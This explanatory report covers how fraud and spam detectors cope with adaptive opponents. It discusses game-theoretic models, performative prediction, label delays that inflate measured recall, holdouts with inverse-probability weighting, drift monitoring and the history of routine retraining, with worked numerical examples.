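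The theory counts the opponent's tests but ignores any losses from making them. This suits email, where a spammer can send test messages to his own account. It suits card fraud less well, because a failed test can lose the fraudster a stolen card. The theory also assumes that the filter stays the same, but an operator who retrains it during the tests makes the earlier results less useful. Even so, the result weakens the case for secrecy, since an opponent doesn't need to reconstruct the model to find a disguise that sacrifices little.

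### Who moves first

The order of moves affects which detector is best. Suppose an operator can check half of all payments, and that fraudsters can choose between day and night. If he checks only night payments, the fraudsters switch to daytime and he catches nothing. If he responds by checking only daytime payments, they switch back. But if he commits to checking a random half of the payments at all hours, he catches half of the fraud whenever it occurs.

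In a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) commits to a choice, and the other (the follower) sees it before responding. In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (2011), Brückner and Scheffer model the operator as the leader and the spammer as the follower. The operator then chooses the filter that will do best after the spammer has responded, rather than the one that does best on today's mail. This makes training harder, because the operator has to work out the spammer's response to each candidate filter before judging it.

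The model pessimistically assumes that the follower sees the whole detector. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, instead had both players choose at the same time, and worked out when such a game has exactly one equilibrium. The operator can then train a detector for that equilibrium directly, whereas an operator who prepares for one of several may do badly against an opponent who plays another. Brückner and colleagues derived two such training methods and tested them on email spam.

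Real opponents fall somewhere between the two models, since they see a detector's decisions but not its workings.

### People who game a published rule

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies rules that people can read, for instance in school admissions or lending. It argues that secrecy is a poor defence because rules leak and people can infer them from decisions. In its game, Jury publishes a rule and Contestant may then change his features. Contestant receives 1 if accepted and −1 if rejected, so he changes his features only if doing so costs him less than 2.

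Hardt and colleagues use the example of the number of books in a child's home, which predicts success at school but which parents can easily increase. Suppose a school wants to admit children from homes with more than 50 books, each book costs 0.1, and admission is worth 2 to parents. Parents are then willing to buy up to 19 books, since a twentieth would bring the cost to 2. If the school publishes a requirement of 70, a family with 51 books buys 19 and qualifies, while a family with 50 would need 20 and doesn't bother. The school admits exactly the children it wanted, even though some parents bought books to qualify.

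This works because the cost is "separable", meaning it depends on the difference between a value for the new state and a value for the old one. For such costs, Hardt and colleagues gave an efficient method that can get arbitrarily close to the best possible rule. They also proved that closely approximating the best rule is NP-hard for costs in general, so an efficient method for all cases probably doesn't exist.

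Raising the requirement would work much less well against fraud. In the book example, it depends on deserving families buying books too, but most honest shoppers never think about the fraud detector. If an operator tightens a rule to allow for disguise, honest customers who fall between the old and new thresholds won't change their behavior and will become false positives.

Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They gave each of 15 features a value for how hard it would be for a spammer to change. They rated removing a web address as hard, because a spammer needs the link, and adding words as easy. Their classifier was more accurate than a standard one even when there was little gaming and the assumed values were partly wrong. But the researchers simulated the gaming and called their values "rather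 arbitrary", so the test doesn't show how real spammers would have responded.

Later work has relaxed the assumption that people know the rule. According to the short review in *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (2026), Ghalme and colleagues measured a "price of opacity" when people have to learn the classifier for themselves, and Cohen and colleagues found that releasing partial information can improve accuracy. Publishing part of a rule makes sense when many of the people who respond to it are honest applicants, but for a fraud detector it would mostly help fraudsters.

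### Performative prediction

All these games require a description of what the opponent wants and what his changes cost him. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) instead assumed only that a model with parameters θ leads to a data distribution D(θ), and asked what happens when an operator keeps retraining the model. Fraud detection is among their examples of performative prediction.

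In their basic procedure, the operator deploys a model, waits for the data to respond, fits the best model for the new data and repeats. The model is "performatively stable" if retraining no longer changes it. Whether the procedure reaches such a point depends on three quantities:

- **Sensitivity, ε.** If the parameters change by some distance, the data distribution moves by at most ε times that distance. The movement is measured as the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, like moving a pile of earth.
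- **Curvature, γ.** The loss, which scores the model's errors, curves upwards by at least γ in every direction. High curvature holds the best model in place when the data shift a little.
- **Smoothness, β.** The slope of the loss changes by at most β for each unit of change in the parameters or the data. A smoother loss has a smaller β.

Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If ε < γ/β, this factor is below 1 and the process converges. Ten rounds reduce the distance by 99.9 per cent if the factor is 0.5, but the same reduction can take 66 rounds if it is 0.9.

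For example, suppose a model has a single parameter θ, its estimate of the average fraudulent payment in euros, and the loss is ½(θ − z)² for a fraud of size z. Then γ and β are both 1, and retraining sets θ to the latest average. Suppose also that fraudsters avoid the estimated amount, so that their average payment is 150 − εθ. If ε is 0.5 and the first estimate is 140, the next estimates are 80, 110, 95 and 102.5, converging to 100. If ε is 1, the estimates alternate between 140 and 10 indefinitely.

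Perdomo and colleagues give a worse case. A model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. With retraining, the prediction alternates between 1 and 0 and is as wrong as possible every time, as with the operator who keeps switching between day and night. Always predicting ½ would reduce the squared error from 1 to ¼. No stable point exists because a tiny change in the model can reverse the outcome, so no finite ε describes the response.

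A stable detector can still be a poor one. It is the best model for the fraud it provokes, but another model might have provoked fraud that was easier to catch. Perdomo and colleagues showed that the stable and the best models are close together when sensitivity is low and curvature is high, so an operator in that position loses little by only retraining.

The researchers tested this on credit scoring, using data from 18,357 real loan applicants and simulating their responses. Applicants could alter three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines. Retraining settled within a few rounds when sensitivity was low but failed to settle when it was high. A slower variant, which adjusts the model slightly each round instead of refitting it, also settled at low sensitivities, even though every value tested was above the limit covered by the researchers' proof. Retraining may therefore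 still converge when the proof's conditions aren't met, but this isn't guaranteed.

### Which assumptions fraud breaks

Fraud fits several of these conditions poorly. One condition is that a small change in the detector causes only a small change in the data, but in Dalvi's game a spammer either disguises a message fully or leaves it alone. Across many spammers with different costs, these responses may average out to a fairly smooth change, though spammers who all follow one tutorial may switch together. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (2022) points out that ε also grows when features are easier to manipulate, so the guarantee is weakest when manipulation is easiest, which is when an operator most needs it.

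The framework also requires D(θ) to stay the same over time, so redeploying last year's detector would bring back last year's fraud. This requirement can fail because fraudsters remember what worked and a new breach can supply them with different cards.

Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, allow for some outside change. Their data are a mixture:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ) D(θ) + αₜ Pₜ

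Here Pₜ is the part that changes for reasons unrelated to the detector, such as the season, and αₜ is its share. The factor for each retraining becomes (1 − αₜ)εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is 1.6, the original theorem doesn't guarantee convergence, but if half the data are unaffected by the detector, the factor is 0.8 and retraining moves towards the stable point again. Most honest customers do not respond to the detector, so their data help retraining converge. An operator who gives fraud cases extra weight in training to make up for their rarity loses part of this benefit.

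The stable point now moves as Pₜ changes, and retraining has to follow it. Lee and Zrnic showed that the total extra loss compared with always being at the stable point is limited by how far that point moves. With a factor of 0.8, each unit of movement can add five times as much loss as it would if the data did not respond to the detector. Retraining on recent data therefore works when outside change is slow and fails when it is fast and unpredictable. This describes an operator's position more realistically than convergence to a fixed model does. It still leaves out opponents who get better with practice, because D(θ) does not change and Pₜ can't depend on the detector.

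Lee and Zrnic also analyse methods that aim for the best model, not just a stable one. These methods deploy slightly altered models to measure how the data change in response. To use them, a payment company would have to run detectors it expected to be worse and accept the extra fraud or false positives while it took these measurements.

Label delay breaks another assumption, that the operator can train on the opponent's response to his current detector. *SR-Fraud* (2026) tests a language-model agent on payment fraud in a simulation that runs in weekly cycles and withholds each week's outcomes for two more weeks, so the policy for week 10 uses nothing later than week 8. If fraudsters alternated between two methods every two weeks, a detector trained only on the latest labelled week would always be fitted to the method they had just dropped.

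Perdomo and colleagues' main theorem also assumes that the operator sees the whole distribution. With a limited sample, their proof needs ε to be below half the usual limit, and the number of cases required grows exponentially with the number of features. No company could collect enough cases for a detector like Stripe's, which has hundreds of features. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) allows for this uncertainty by having the operator fit the worst case among all distributions close to the observed data. Under the paper's conditions, the method converges to the neighbourhood of a stable point, though not necessarily to the point itself. If the observed data were accurate, preparing for the worst case can make the detector too cautious.

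Many modern detectors also fail the curvature condition, because a neural network's loss has many local minima instead of one. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the three conditions fails. An operator can add curvature by penalising large parameters, but Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that this may remove the equilibria worth finding.

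They also found that, in general, a cleverer procedure can't succeed where retraining fails. Once εβ/γ is slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model is as hard as finding an equilibrium in an arbitrary game, a problem with no known efficient method. This holds even for a simple squared loss and data that respond linearly to the model. The result concerns the hardest cases, and a particular fraud problem may be much easier. But an operator whose retraining keeps cycling can't count on a better algorithm to stop it, and may do better to reduce ε by making the detector's features harder to manipulate.

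## Why can a detector look accurate while it is being evaded?

A detector can look accurate while opponents evade it because its operator has labels for only some cases. A missed fraud gets its label weeks or months later, when the cardholder disputes the payment. A blocked payment usually never gets one, because there is nothing to dispute. If the operator counts every blocked payment as fraud and waits for disputes to reveal the misses, the detector seems to catch nearly everything.

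### How long labels take

Disputes, chargebacks and investigations take 30 to 180 days to establish whether a card payment was fraudulent, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026). Some fraud labels arrive sooner, because a cardholder may notice a strange payment within days. In consumer credit the delay is 12 to 36 months, since a lender must wait to see whether the borrower repays. Reports of suspected money laundering may take years to resolve.

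Solozobov gives these ranges as background and did not measure them, so they indicate the scale of the problem rather than the typical delay. His companion paper, *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), adds that payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more before they evaluate a fraud model. Banks then need more time to test and approve a replacement.

Spam and abuse filters depend heavily on user reports, which cover only some of the misses. Many of these labels never arrive at all, rather than arriving late as chargebacks do. A recipient has to open the message, recognise it as spam and report it, and many people just delete it. Recipients are also least likely to recognise the most convincing phishing emails. Some abuse has no obvious victim. For example, if somebody creates a thousand fake accounts to make a business look popular, nobody receives a message they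 could report.

### How evasion disappears from the dashboard

Suppose fraudsters attempt 20 payments a day and the detector blocks 16 of them, a recall of 80 per cent. They then find a disguise that works and make more attempts with it. There are now 30 frauds a day and the detector still blocks 16, so recall has fallen to 53 per cent. If cardholders have reported only a tenth of the misses so far, the operator's figures look like this:

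| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds per day | 20 | 30 |
| Blocked | 16 | 16 |
| Missed | 4 | 14 |
| True recall | 80% | 53% |
| Misses reported so far | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Recall on the dashboard | 98% | 92% |

True recall has fallen by 27 percentage points, but the dashboard figure has fallen by only 6, because a blocked payment counts immediately while a missed fraudulent payment counts only after somebody reports it. The example assumes that every blocked payment was fraudulent.

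The dashboard can even show an improvement. Once cardholders have reported every fraud the detector missed before the change, the figure for that period settles at 80 per cent. An operator who compares that with last week's 92 per cent will conclude that the detector has got better.

A fairer comparison uses periods of the same age, such as last week's figure now and an earlier week's figure as it stood one week later. The number of reported misses is more informative here than recall, because it rises in the same proportion as the true number of misses, from about 3 a week to about 10. An operator who knows that a tenth of misses are normally reported by this point can also multiply the reports by ten to get 14 misses a day and the correct recall of 53 per cent.

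This correction works only if people keep reporting fraud at the same speed. Solozobov warns that the estimate becomes unreliable when the reporting pattern shifts, and that the cases reported first may differ from the rest. Suppose fraudsters switch to small payments that cardholders tend to overlook, so that only 4 per cent of misses have been reported. The operator would then see 0.56 reports a day, estimate 5.6 misses and calculate a recall of 74 per cent.

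Delay alone does not inflate recall. If labels for blocked and missed fraud arrived equally late, the dashboard would show the correct recall for an earlier date. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, simulated a stream of credit decisions in which labels for bad cases arrived after about 60 further cases and labels for good ones after about 5. Over 200 runs, recall calculated from the labels that had arrived was on average only 0.3 points too low. But the population in this simulation never changed, so old labels still described current cases. When fraudsters adapt, a correct figure for three months ago may describe a kind of fraud they have since abandoned.

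### What happened to the blocked payments?

The record of a blocked payment looks the same whether the payment came from a thief or an honest customer. A thief's blocked payment never appears as a charge for the cardholder to dispute. An honest customer may try another card or shop elsewhere, and few contact the company to prove their innocence.

Treating all blocked payments as fraud can be badly wrong, because when fraud is rare, even a very low false-positive rate can produce as many wrong blocks as right ones. Stripe's *How we built it* puts fraud at about 1 in 1,000 payments and reports that Radar wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of legitimate ones. If both figures describe the same traffic, a million payments contain about 1,000 frauds, and Radar blocks about 999 of the legitimate payments. Even if Radar caught every fraud, only about half of the blocked payments would be fraudulent. If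 it caught 80 per cent of frauds, the proportion would be 44 per cent. These results are rough because both of Stripe's figures are rounded.

The error can hide a much worse failure than the one in the table. If the detector now catches only 6 of the 30 daily frauds but also blocks 10 payments from honest customers, it still blocks 16 payments a day. With a tenth of the 24 missed frauds reported, the dashboard shows a recall of 87 per cent, while the true recall is 20 per cent. An operator could produce this result by lowering the threshold in response to rising losses, because the dashboard counts each additional false positive as another fraud caught.

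Leaving out the blocked payments that have no label causes the opposite error. The original detector catches 16 of 20 frauds a day. If the operator checks a random tenth of the blocked payments and eventually gets a label for every miss, the labelled cases include an average of 1.6 caught frauds and 4 missed ones a day, so recall seems to be 29 per cent instead of 80. The operator needs a way to estimate the total number of caught frauds from the few payments checked.

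### Holdouts

An operator can estimate how many blocked cases were really fraudulent by using a holdout, a small random share of cases on which the detector's decision is not enforced. Suppose a detector blocks 1,000 payments in a week and the operator releases a random 5 per cent of them. Of these 50 payments, 30 prove to be fraudulent. Each released payment represents 20 blocked ones, so about 600 of the 1,000 were fraudulent and 400 were false positives. If the detector also missed 150 frauds that week, its recall was about 600 out of 750, or 80 per cent. Counting every blocked payment as fraud would have put recall at 87 per cent.

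With only 50 released payments, the estimate is rough. Given sampling error alone, the true number of frauds could easily be anywhere from about 460 to 740. Releasing four times as many payments would halve the width of this range but also let through four times as much fraud.

The general method is inverse-probability weighting. If case *i* had a probability pᵢ of getting a label, it counts 1/pᵢ times:

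estimated number of frauds = Σ yᵢ / pᵢ

The sum covers all labelled cases, where yᵢ is 1 for fraud and 0 for a legitimate case. A payment that the detector allows has a probability of 1, provided its label eventually arrives, so it counts once.

The probability of release can differ between payments. Suppose 800 blocked payments scored just above the threshold and 200 scored much higher. The operator releases 10 per cent of the first group and finds 40 frauds among 80 payments. He releases 5 per cent of the second and finds 9 among 10. The weighted total is 40 × 10 + 9 × 20, or 580 frauds. The operator gets most of his labels near the threshold, where he is least sure of the decision, and releases a smaller share of the payments that are almost certainly fraudulent.

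Prati and de Faria tested the weighting on 284,807 real card transactions, of which 0.173 per cent were fraudulent. All of them were labelled, so the researchers could hide some labels and compare each estimate with the true value. They kept the labels of all the payments that a simple model would have allowed and of a random 10 per cent of those it flagged. Over 15 repetitions, recall calculated from the remaining labels without weighting was 43 points too low on average. With weighting, the average error was half a point.

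The result confirms the method, but the detector was unrealistic. In one run, it flagged so many payments that 23 per cent of all labels were hidden, and fewer than 1 in 100 flagged payments was fraudulent. A real operator would block far fewer payments and so have far fewer to sample from. In a simulated stream of 2,000 credit decisions, the weighted estimate of recall averaged within 3 points of the true value, but typically varied by 14 points from run to run. When the researchers weighted recent card payments so heavily that fewer than two frauds effectively counted, the estimate was almost useless.

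Weighting also requires the correct probability of each case being labelled. Prati and de Faria simulated an audit that labelled 30 per cent of the flagged bad cases but only 5 per cent of the flagged good ones. Weights that ignored this difference overstated recall by 23 points. The same could happen if reviewers chose to check the most suspicious blocked payments. Customers who complain about a blocked payment are a sample biased in the other direction, because a thief has less reason to call the company.

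### Who pays for the labels

The shop loses money on the fraud it releases. Suppose each of the 50 released payments is for €80, and the goods cost the shop €60. The 30 frauds cost it €1,800 in goods once the cardholders get their money back. The 20 honest sales, which the detector would have blocked, earn it €400. The labels therefore cost €1,400, before any fees or staff time.

If a payment company runs the holdout, it gets the labels, but the shop that ships the goods may bear the loss, and the cardholder has to notice the charge and dispute it. A better model benefits every shop that uses the company, so it would be fairer for the company to reimburse the shops whose payments it releases. An email holdout can harm people who never agreed to take part. For example, the filter might deliver a phishing message to someone who then loses their savings. An email provider can avoid this by having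 people review a random sample of blocked messages without delivering them. Reviewers make mistakes, but if they cannot see the filter's score, their decisions do not depend on it.

An operator can also limit losses by releasing only small payments, but then learns nothing about large ones, and weighting the released payments cannot fill that gap. Drawing the lottery once for each card or device, rather than for each attempt, also makes sense, because a fraudster who tries 20 times with a separate 5 per cent chance each time has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one payment through.

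Manapat, a manager at Stripe, described this approach in the abstract of a conference talk, *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*. He explains that Stripe's models "dictate actions that directly change outcomes", so their decisions alter the data that the company uses to judge them. His solution was to add randomness to the live system, which let the company evaluate its current models correctly and collect unbiased training data for new ones. "Counterfactual" refers to what a holdout measures, which is what would have happened to a blocked payment if the detector had let it through.

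Holdouts do not remove the delay, because chargebacks still arrive weeks or months after a payment is released. They also do not reveal missed fraud that nobody reports. An operator can look for it by reviewing a random sample of allowed payments, but this is slow when fraud is rare. If 1 in 5,000 allowed payments is fraudulent, reviewers must check an average of 5,000 to find one.

### Monitoring without labels

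While waiting for labels, operators watch the detector's inputs and scores, which they have immediately. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of cases in each range of a feature or score with its share in an earlier period:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) · ln(aᵢ / bᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the present share of cases in range *i* and bᵢ the earlier share. Suppose 90 per cent of payments used to have low scores, 8 per cent medium and 2 per cent high, and the shares are now 80, 15 and 5 per cent. The index is 0.08. Many financial companies treat an index above 0.2 as a significant shift, so they would get no alarm even though the share of high scores has more than doubled.

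Monitoring of this kind detects changes in P(x), the mix of incoming cases. It cannot detect a change in P(y | x), the probability of fraud for given features, if the mix stays the same. For example, suppose most customers who change their delivery address on a shopping site have moved house. Later, fewer customers move, but thieves who have taken over accounts change enough addresses to keep the total the same. Many more of the address changes now indicate fraud.

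Solozobov tested three kinds of label-free monitoring on 590,540 online payments covering 182 days. He trained a simple model on the first 30 days and divided the rest into five periods. The monitors measured shifts in scores, shifts in features and the model's uncertainty, and he combined their readings with the age and completeness of the labels. He then altered the data in three ways:

| Change to the data | Periods in which the combined score reacted |
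|---|---|
| Random noise added to three features | 5 of 5 |
| Noise added and some labels changed | 5 of 5 |
| Fraud relabelled as legitimate, features unchanged | 0 of 5 |

The last result was certain in advance because the monitors did not use the labels. Changing the labels could not affect the readings, even when the recorded fraud rate fell to 0.2 per cent. Solozobov got the same result in his study of 1.37 million loans, where the difference was exactly zero in every period.

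The perfect detection rates are also weaker evidence than they look. The noise was so strong that the index for features reached 12.9 to 15.1, more than 50 times the study's alarm level of 0.25. Solozobov also counted a change as detected if the combined score fell more than 0.05 below its value for the same period without the change, but a real operator has no unaltered copy of this month's payments to compare with. Because detection relied on this comparison, the experiment doesn't measure an ordinary false-alarm rate. In the loan data, natural changes over the years alone pushed the combined severity score to its maximum in later periods, so an alarm based on it would eventually have stayed on.

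Evasion rarely preserves P(x) exactly, although Solozobov describes it that way. Opponents who change their behaviour also change the mix of cases, unless something else cancels out the difference. But the change is hard to detect because fraud is such a small part of the traffic. In the earlier example of fraudsters who switched from night to daytime payments, the stability index is only about 0.0004, roughly 1/500 of the usual alarm level. Watching narrower groups of payments makes such a change easier to see but requires more alarms. Some opponents also deliberately keep their changes small enough to avoid triggering an alarm.

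Some shifts in P(x) are hard to detect even with a suitable test and no opponent. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025), Tan, Shih and colleagues at American Express compared seven methods on simulated data with 100 features, under a fixed limit on computing time. When nothing had changed, the methods raised false alarms in 3 to 6 per cent of 100 simulations, close to the intended 5 per cent. Their ability to detect real changes differed enormously, as two of the methods show:

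| Change in the data | Missed by a separate test of each feature | Missed by comparing all features together in batches |
|---|---|---|
| Every average moves by 0.01 to 0.04 standard deviations | 0% | 91–98% |
| Features become slightly correlated | 91–99% | 0–5% |

The separate tests used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They cannot detect a new relation between features if each feature looks normal alone. A fraudster can produce this kind of change by combining an ordinary amount with an ordinary delivery country in an unusual way. The batch method, which used Kullback–Leibler divergence, detected the new relation easily but almost always missed the shift in averages. An operator therefore needs several methods or a good guess about what will change. The KS tests had nearly 88,000 new cases in the first experiment. In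 a second experiment with windows of 5,000, they missed the smallest shift in averages 91 per cent of the time.

### How often monitors raise false alarms

Staff who see too many false alarms stop responding to them. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with 14 features and no drift. The stability index raised a false alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, on 12.2 days with 150, on 1.6 with 200, and on none with 300.

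Small batches cause false alarms because the index counts random variation as change. When an operator divides a feature into ten ranges and compares a batch of n cases with a much larger reference set, chance alone produces an average index of about 9/n. For 50 cases, that is 0.18, close to the alarm level of 0.2, and with 14 features at least one is almost certain to exceed that level. For 200 cases, the average is 0.045. A large payment company has far more than 200 cases a day, but a small shop, or an analyst looking at one country and card type, may not.

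Singh's figures for the KS test are harder to trust. They show false alarms on an average of at most 0.4 of the 30 days, but even one test a day at the 5 per cent level should produce them on about 1.5. Singh also claims that a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, substantially reduced false alarms, but the paper's tables give identical counts with and without it.

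Very large samples cause a different problem, because statistical tests can then detect changes too small to matter. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models in which every KS test was highly significant but none of the changes made a practical difference.

False alarms are also a problem for monitors that use labels. Prati and de Faria simulated monitors that received every label immediately and checked the detector's error rates after each case. An alarm level suitable for a single check produced at least one false alarm in 8 to 68 per cent of runs in which nothing changed, because each run contained hundreds or thousands of checks. They then raised the level until only 5 per cent of such runs gave a false alarm. At that level, their main monitor detected a sudden 20-point fall in recall in only 53 per cent of runs. In the shorter runs, it detected 19 per cent of these falls when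 about 25 frauds followed the change, and 85 per cent when about 250 did. At 20 to 30 frauds a day, an operator would therefore need a week or more of complete labels to be reasonably sure of noticing such a fall.

### Why the model's own confidence is a poor guide

Another way to estimate recall without labels is to add up the model's predicted probabilities. This works if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 30 per cent of the payments it scores at 30 per cent are fraudulent, and likewise for other scores. Suppose it blocks 20 payments scored at 80 per cent and allows 1,000 scored at 1 per cent. The estimate is then 16 frauds caught and 10 missed, a recall of 62 per cent.

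Now fraudsters add 20 fraudulent payments, disguised well enough to score 1 per cent each. Those scores add only 0.2 expected frauds, so the estimated recall is still 61 per cent. In fact the model has caught 16 frauds and missed 30, a recall of 35 per cent. The estimate is calculated from the same scores that a successful disguise lowers, so it leaves out almost all of the disguised fraud. Solozobov likewise says that confidence-based performance estimation, a method used in commercial monitoring, typically overestimates performance after such a change.

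Models can be badly calibrated even when no one is trying to evade them. Prati and de Faria trained one to predict flight delays, and its average confidence was 73 per cent but its accuracy was only 64 per cent. On the card data, they used the model's raw scores in place of the labels missing for flagged payments, then estimated its F₁, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if a detector catches most fraud and most of the cases it flags are fraudulent. The estimate was 0.947, while the true value was 0.012. The model had flagged those payments because it scored them as fraud, so using the same scores to check its decisions made nearly all of them look correct.

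Recalibrating the scores using the labels that had arrived lowered the estimate to 0.011. In simulations with eight different sets of probabilities, the error in estimated recall rose steadily, by about 3.5 points for every 10 points of calibration error. Calibration helps a lot, but it requires recent labels from blocked payments as well as allowed ones. When the researchers delayed the labels in the card data, the average error in recall grew from 1 point to 14.

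Solozobov suggests watching other signals that depend less on the model's confidence: disagreement between differently built models, rising complaints, and changes in the share of decisions that staff overrule. He did not test any of these on the payment data. Models that learned from the same old fraud may all miss a new trick, and complaints can rise for reasons unrelated to fraud.

He also suggests checking true outcomes at least every 30 days, rather than waiting the 120 to 180 days that labels can take to become complete. The 30-day figure comes largely from his assumption that evidence loses about 2 per cent of its value each day, so it is not a measured optimum. Chargebacks often arrive too late for that schedule, so an operator would have to contact cardholders or have people review a random sample of both blocked and allowed payments.

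## How did continuous retraining become standard, and how often is enough?

Operators began retraining detectors routinely once software could build one from data in hours, a job that had taken analysts months. How often they should retrain depends on how quickly fraud changes, what each retraining costs and how late the labels arrive. In recent experiments, retraining on a fixed schedule generally worked about as well as retraining only after a drift alarm, or better. However, the drift in those experiments was not a reaction to the detector.

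### Cloned phones

In the 1990s, mobile phones broadcast two unencrypted identification numbers. Thieves picked up these numbers with fairly cheap equipment and programmed them into other phones, and the network billed the thieves' calls to the customer. *Adaptive Fraud Detection* (Fawcett and Provost, 1997) described a system that learned to detect this "cloning" from four months of call records in the New York area. At the time, analysts tuned fraud systems by trial and error, and the fraud could change before they finished.

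The system first looked for rules that separated fraudulent calls from legitimate ones within a single account. If half the customers live in New York and half in Los Angeles, and thieves use each stolen number in the other city, a call from New York is strong evidence of fraud on a Los Angeles account but no evidence of it across all calls. One typical rule was that, on a particular account, a night call from the Bronx had an 89 per cent chance of being fraudulent. The system found 3,630 rules that each applied to at least two of the 879 accounts, and kept 99 that together covered the accounts.

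The system then used these rules to profile each customer over 30 days without fraud. If a customer averaged five minutes of calls a night from the Bronx, with a standard deviation of two minutes, a night with 15 minutes of those calls scored 5, the number of standard deviations above the average. Two kinds of profile for each rule gave 198 measures, and the system kept the 11 most useful.

Finally, the system learned how much weight to give each measure and where to set the threshold. Fawcett and Provost estimated that a false positive cost $5 of an analyst's time and that missed fraud cost 40 cents a minute. They tested the result on 5,000 days of account activity, a fifth of which contained fraud, and averaged ten runs:

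| Detector | Accuracy | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|
| No alarms at all | 80% | $18,111 |
| Checks for overlapping or impossibly distant calls | 82% | $17,578 |
| Alarm on a sudden rise in use | 88% | $6,938 |
| Thirteen hand-built methods combined | 90% | $6,557 |
| Learned detector | 92% | $5,403 |
| Learned and hand-built methods together | 92% | $5,078 |

The learned detector cost about 18 per cent less than the hand-built methods. For retraining, it mattered more that the detector saved labour. The hand-built system had taken several person-months to build, while the learned one took several hours of computer time, so an operator could build a new detector whenever fraud changed.

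Fawcett and Provost tested this adaptability only in a simple form. They varied the share of days with fraud from 1 to 25 per cent and compared a fixed detector with one whose threshold they reset for each share. The reset detector consistently cost less, and its advantage grew as the share moved further from the original 20 per cent. But the kinds of fraud stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't show how well retraining would have caught a new kind.

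Bolton and Hand (2002), in their review *Statistical Fraud Detection*, treated regular updating as an established option. They wrote that operators can update models at fixed times or continuously, and warned that honest customers also change their habits gradually. They also noted that a model trained on labelled fraud can detect only types of fraud that have occurred before, however often it is retrained. Retraining against a new type of fraud therefore starts after the first losses, and operators need other methods, such as looking for unusual accounts, to catch it earlier.

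### Filters that learn from corrections

Email users can label spam as they read, which makes frequent retraining much easier. Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, proposed giving each user two delete buttons, one for ordinary messages and one for spam. In a later article, Graham described a program that goes through the user's mail at intervals and recalculates how strongly each word indicates spam. If "cash" appears in 200 of 1,000 spam messages and 3 of 500 legitimate ones, its spam probability is:

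(200/1,000) / (200/1,000 + 3/500) = 0.971

The filter combines the 15 word spam probabilities furthest from one half. When spammers misspell a word to get past a list of forbidden words, the misspelling soon appears in the spam folder and almost nowhere else. It then becomes stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling, without anybody writing a rule.

Graham trained his filter on about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. He reported that it missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and had no false positives. These figures come from one programmer's mailbox, where words such as "Lisp", a programming language, marked a message as legitimate. Spammers also had little reason yet to adapt to his filter. Filters of this type already existed, but Graham told an interviewer, Haskins, that they had worked badly enough to make people doubt the whole approach.

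Filters can learn from corrections only if users make them. Cormack (2008), in *Email Spam Filtering*, observes that people are more likely to report errors when reporting is easy and they expect it to improve the filter. Even careful users may disagree on as many as 3 per cent of messages. Cormack also distinguishes filters that update their memory after each message from those that update it periodically. Periodic training was common where training needed a lot of computing or human work, so these demands partly determined the interval from the beginning.

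### Testing on a stream of mail

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which ran shared evaluations of search and filtering software, tested spam filters on messages in a fixed order. A filter scored each message, received the correct label and could update itself before the next one.

In 2007 the organisers also withheld some labels. Sculley and Wachman entered three versions of a filter, which trained on the latest 500, 1,000 or 5,000 messages (*Relaxed Online SVMs in the TREC Spam Filtering Track*). The table shows each version's error rate, the chance that it rated a random legitimate message as more likely to be spam than a random spam message. The public collection held 75,419 messages and the private one 161,975.

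| Labels the filters received | Error, public collection | Error, private collection |
|---|---|---|
| Every message | 0.009–0.010% | 0.004–0.017% |
| The first 10,000 messages only | 0.021–0.023% | 0.057–0.069% |
| Up to 1,000 messages chosen by the filter | 0.014–0.048% | – |
| 30,388 messages sent to some of the users | 0.086–0.092% | – |

When the filters received no new labels after the first 10,000 messages, their error rate roughly doubled on the public collection and rose to between 4 and 14 times its former level on the private one. Sculley and Wachman took this as evidence of concept drift. The filters were still very good, ranking fewer than one pair in 1,400 wrongly even at the worst of these rates.

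Which messages were labelled mattered more than how many. One version of the filter used labels for only the 1,000 messages it classified with the least confidence, spread through the stream, and did better than any version with 10,000 labels from the start. Filters trained only on some users' mail did well on those users' later messages but had an error rate of nearly 2 per cent on everyone else's. An email provider may therefore gain more from labelling mail from more of its users than from retraining more often on mail from the same few.

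The best training window also varied by collection. On the public collection, the latest 500 messages worked about as well as the latest 5,000 and took a fourteenth of the computing time. On the private collection, the longer window cut the error rate from 0.017 to 0.004 per cent. The test used recorded messages, so spammers could not respond to a filter's updates.

### One retraining cycle

Retraining is now ordinary practice, but there is little public evidence on how often companies do it. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) calls a fixed schedule the "de facto industrial standard" but gives no figures for payment or email companies. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) cites interviews in which engineers describe reverting bad models as routine. Fraud departments have long kept such details to themselves. Fawcett and Provost complained about this, as did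 Bolton and Hand. A fraudster who knew the retraining schedule could time a new trick to last as long as possible.

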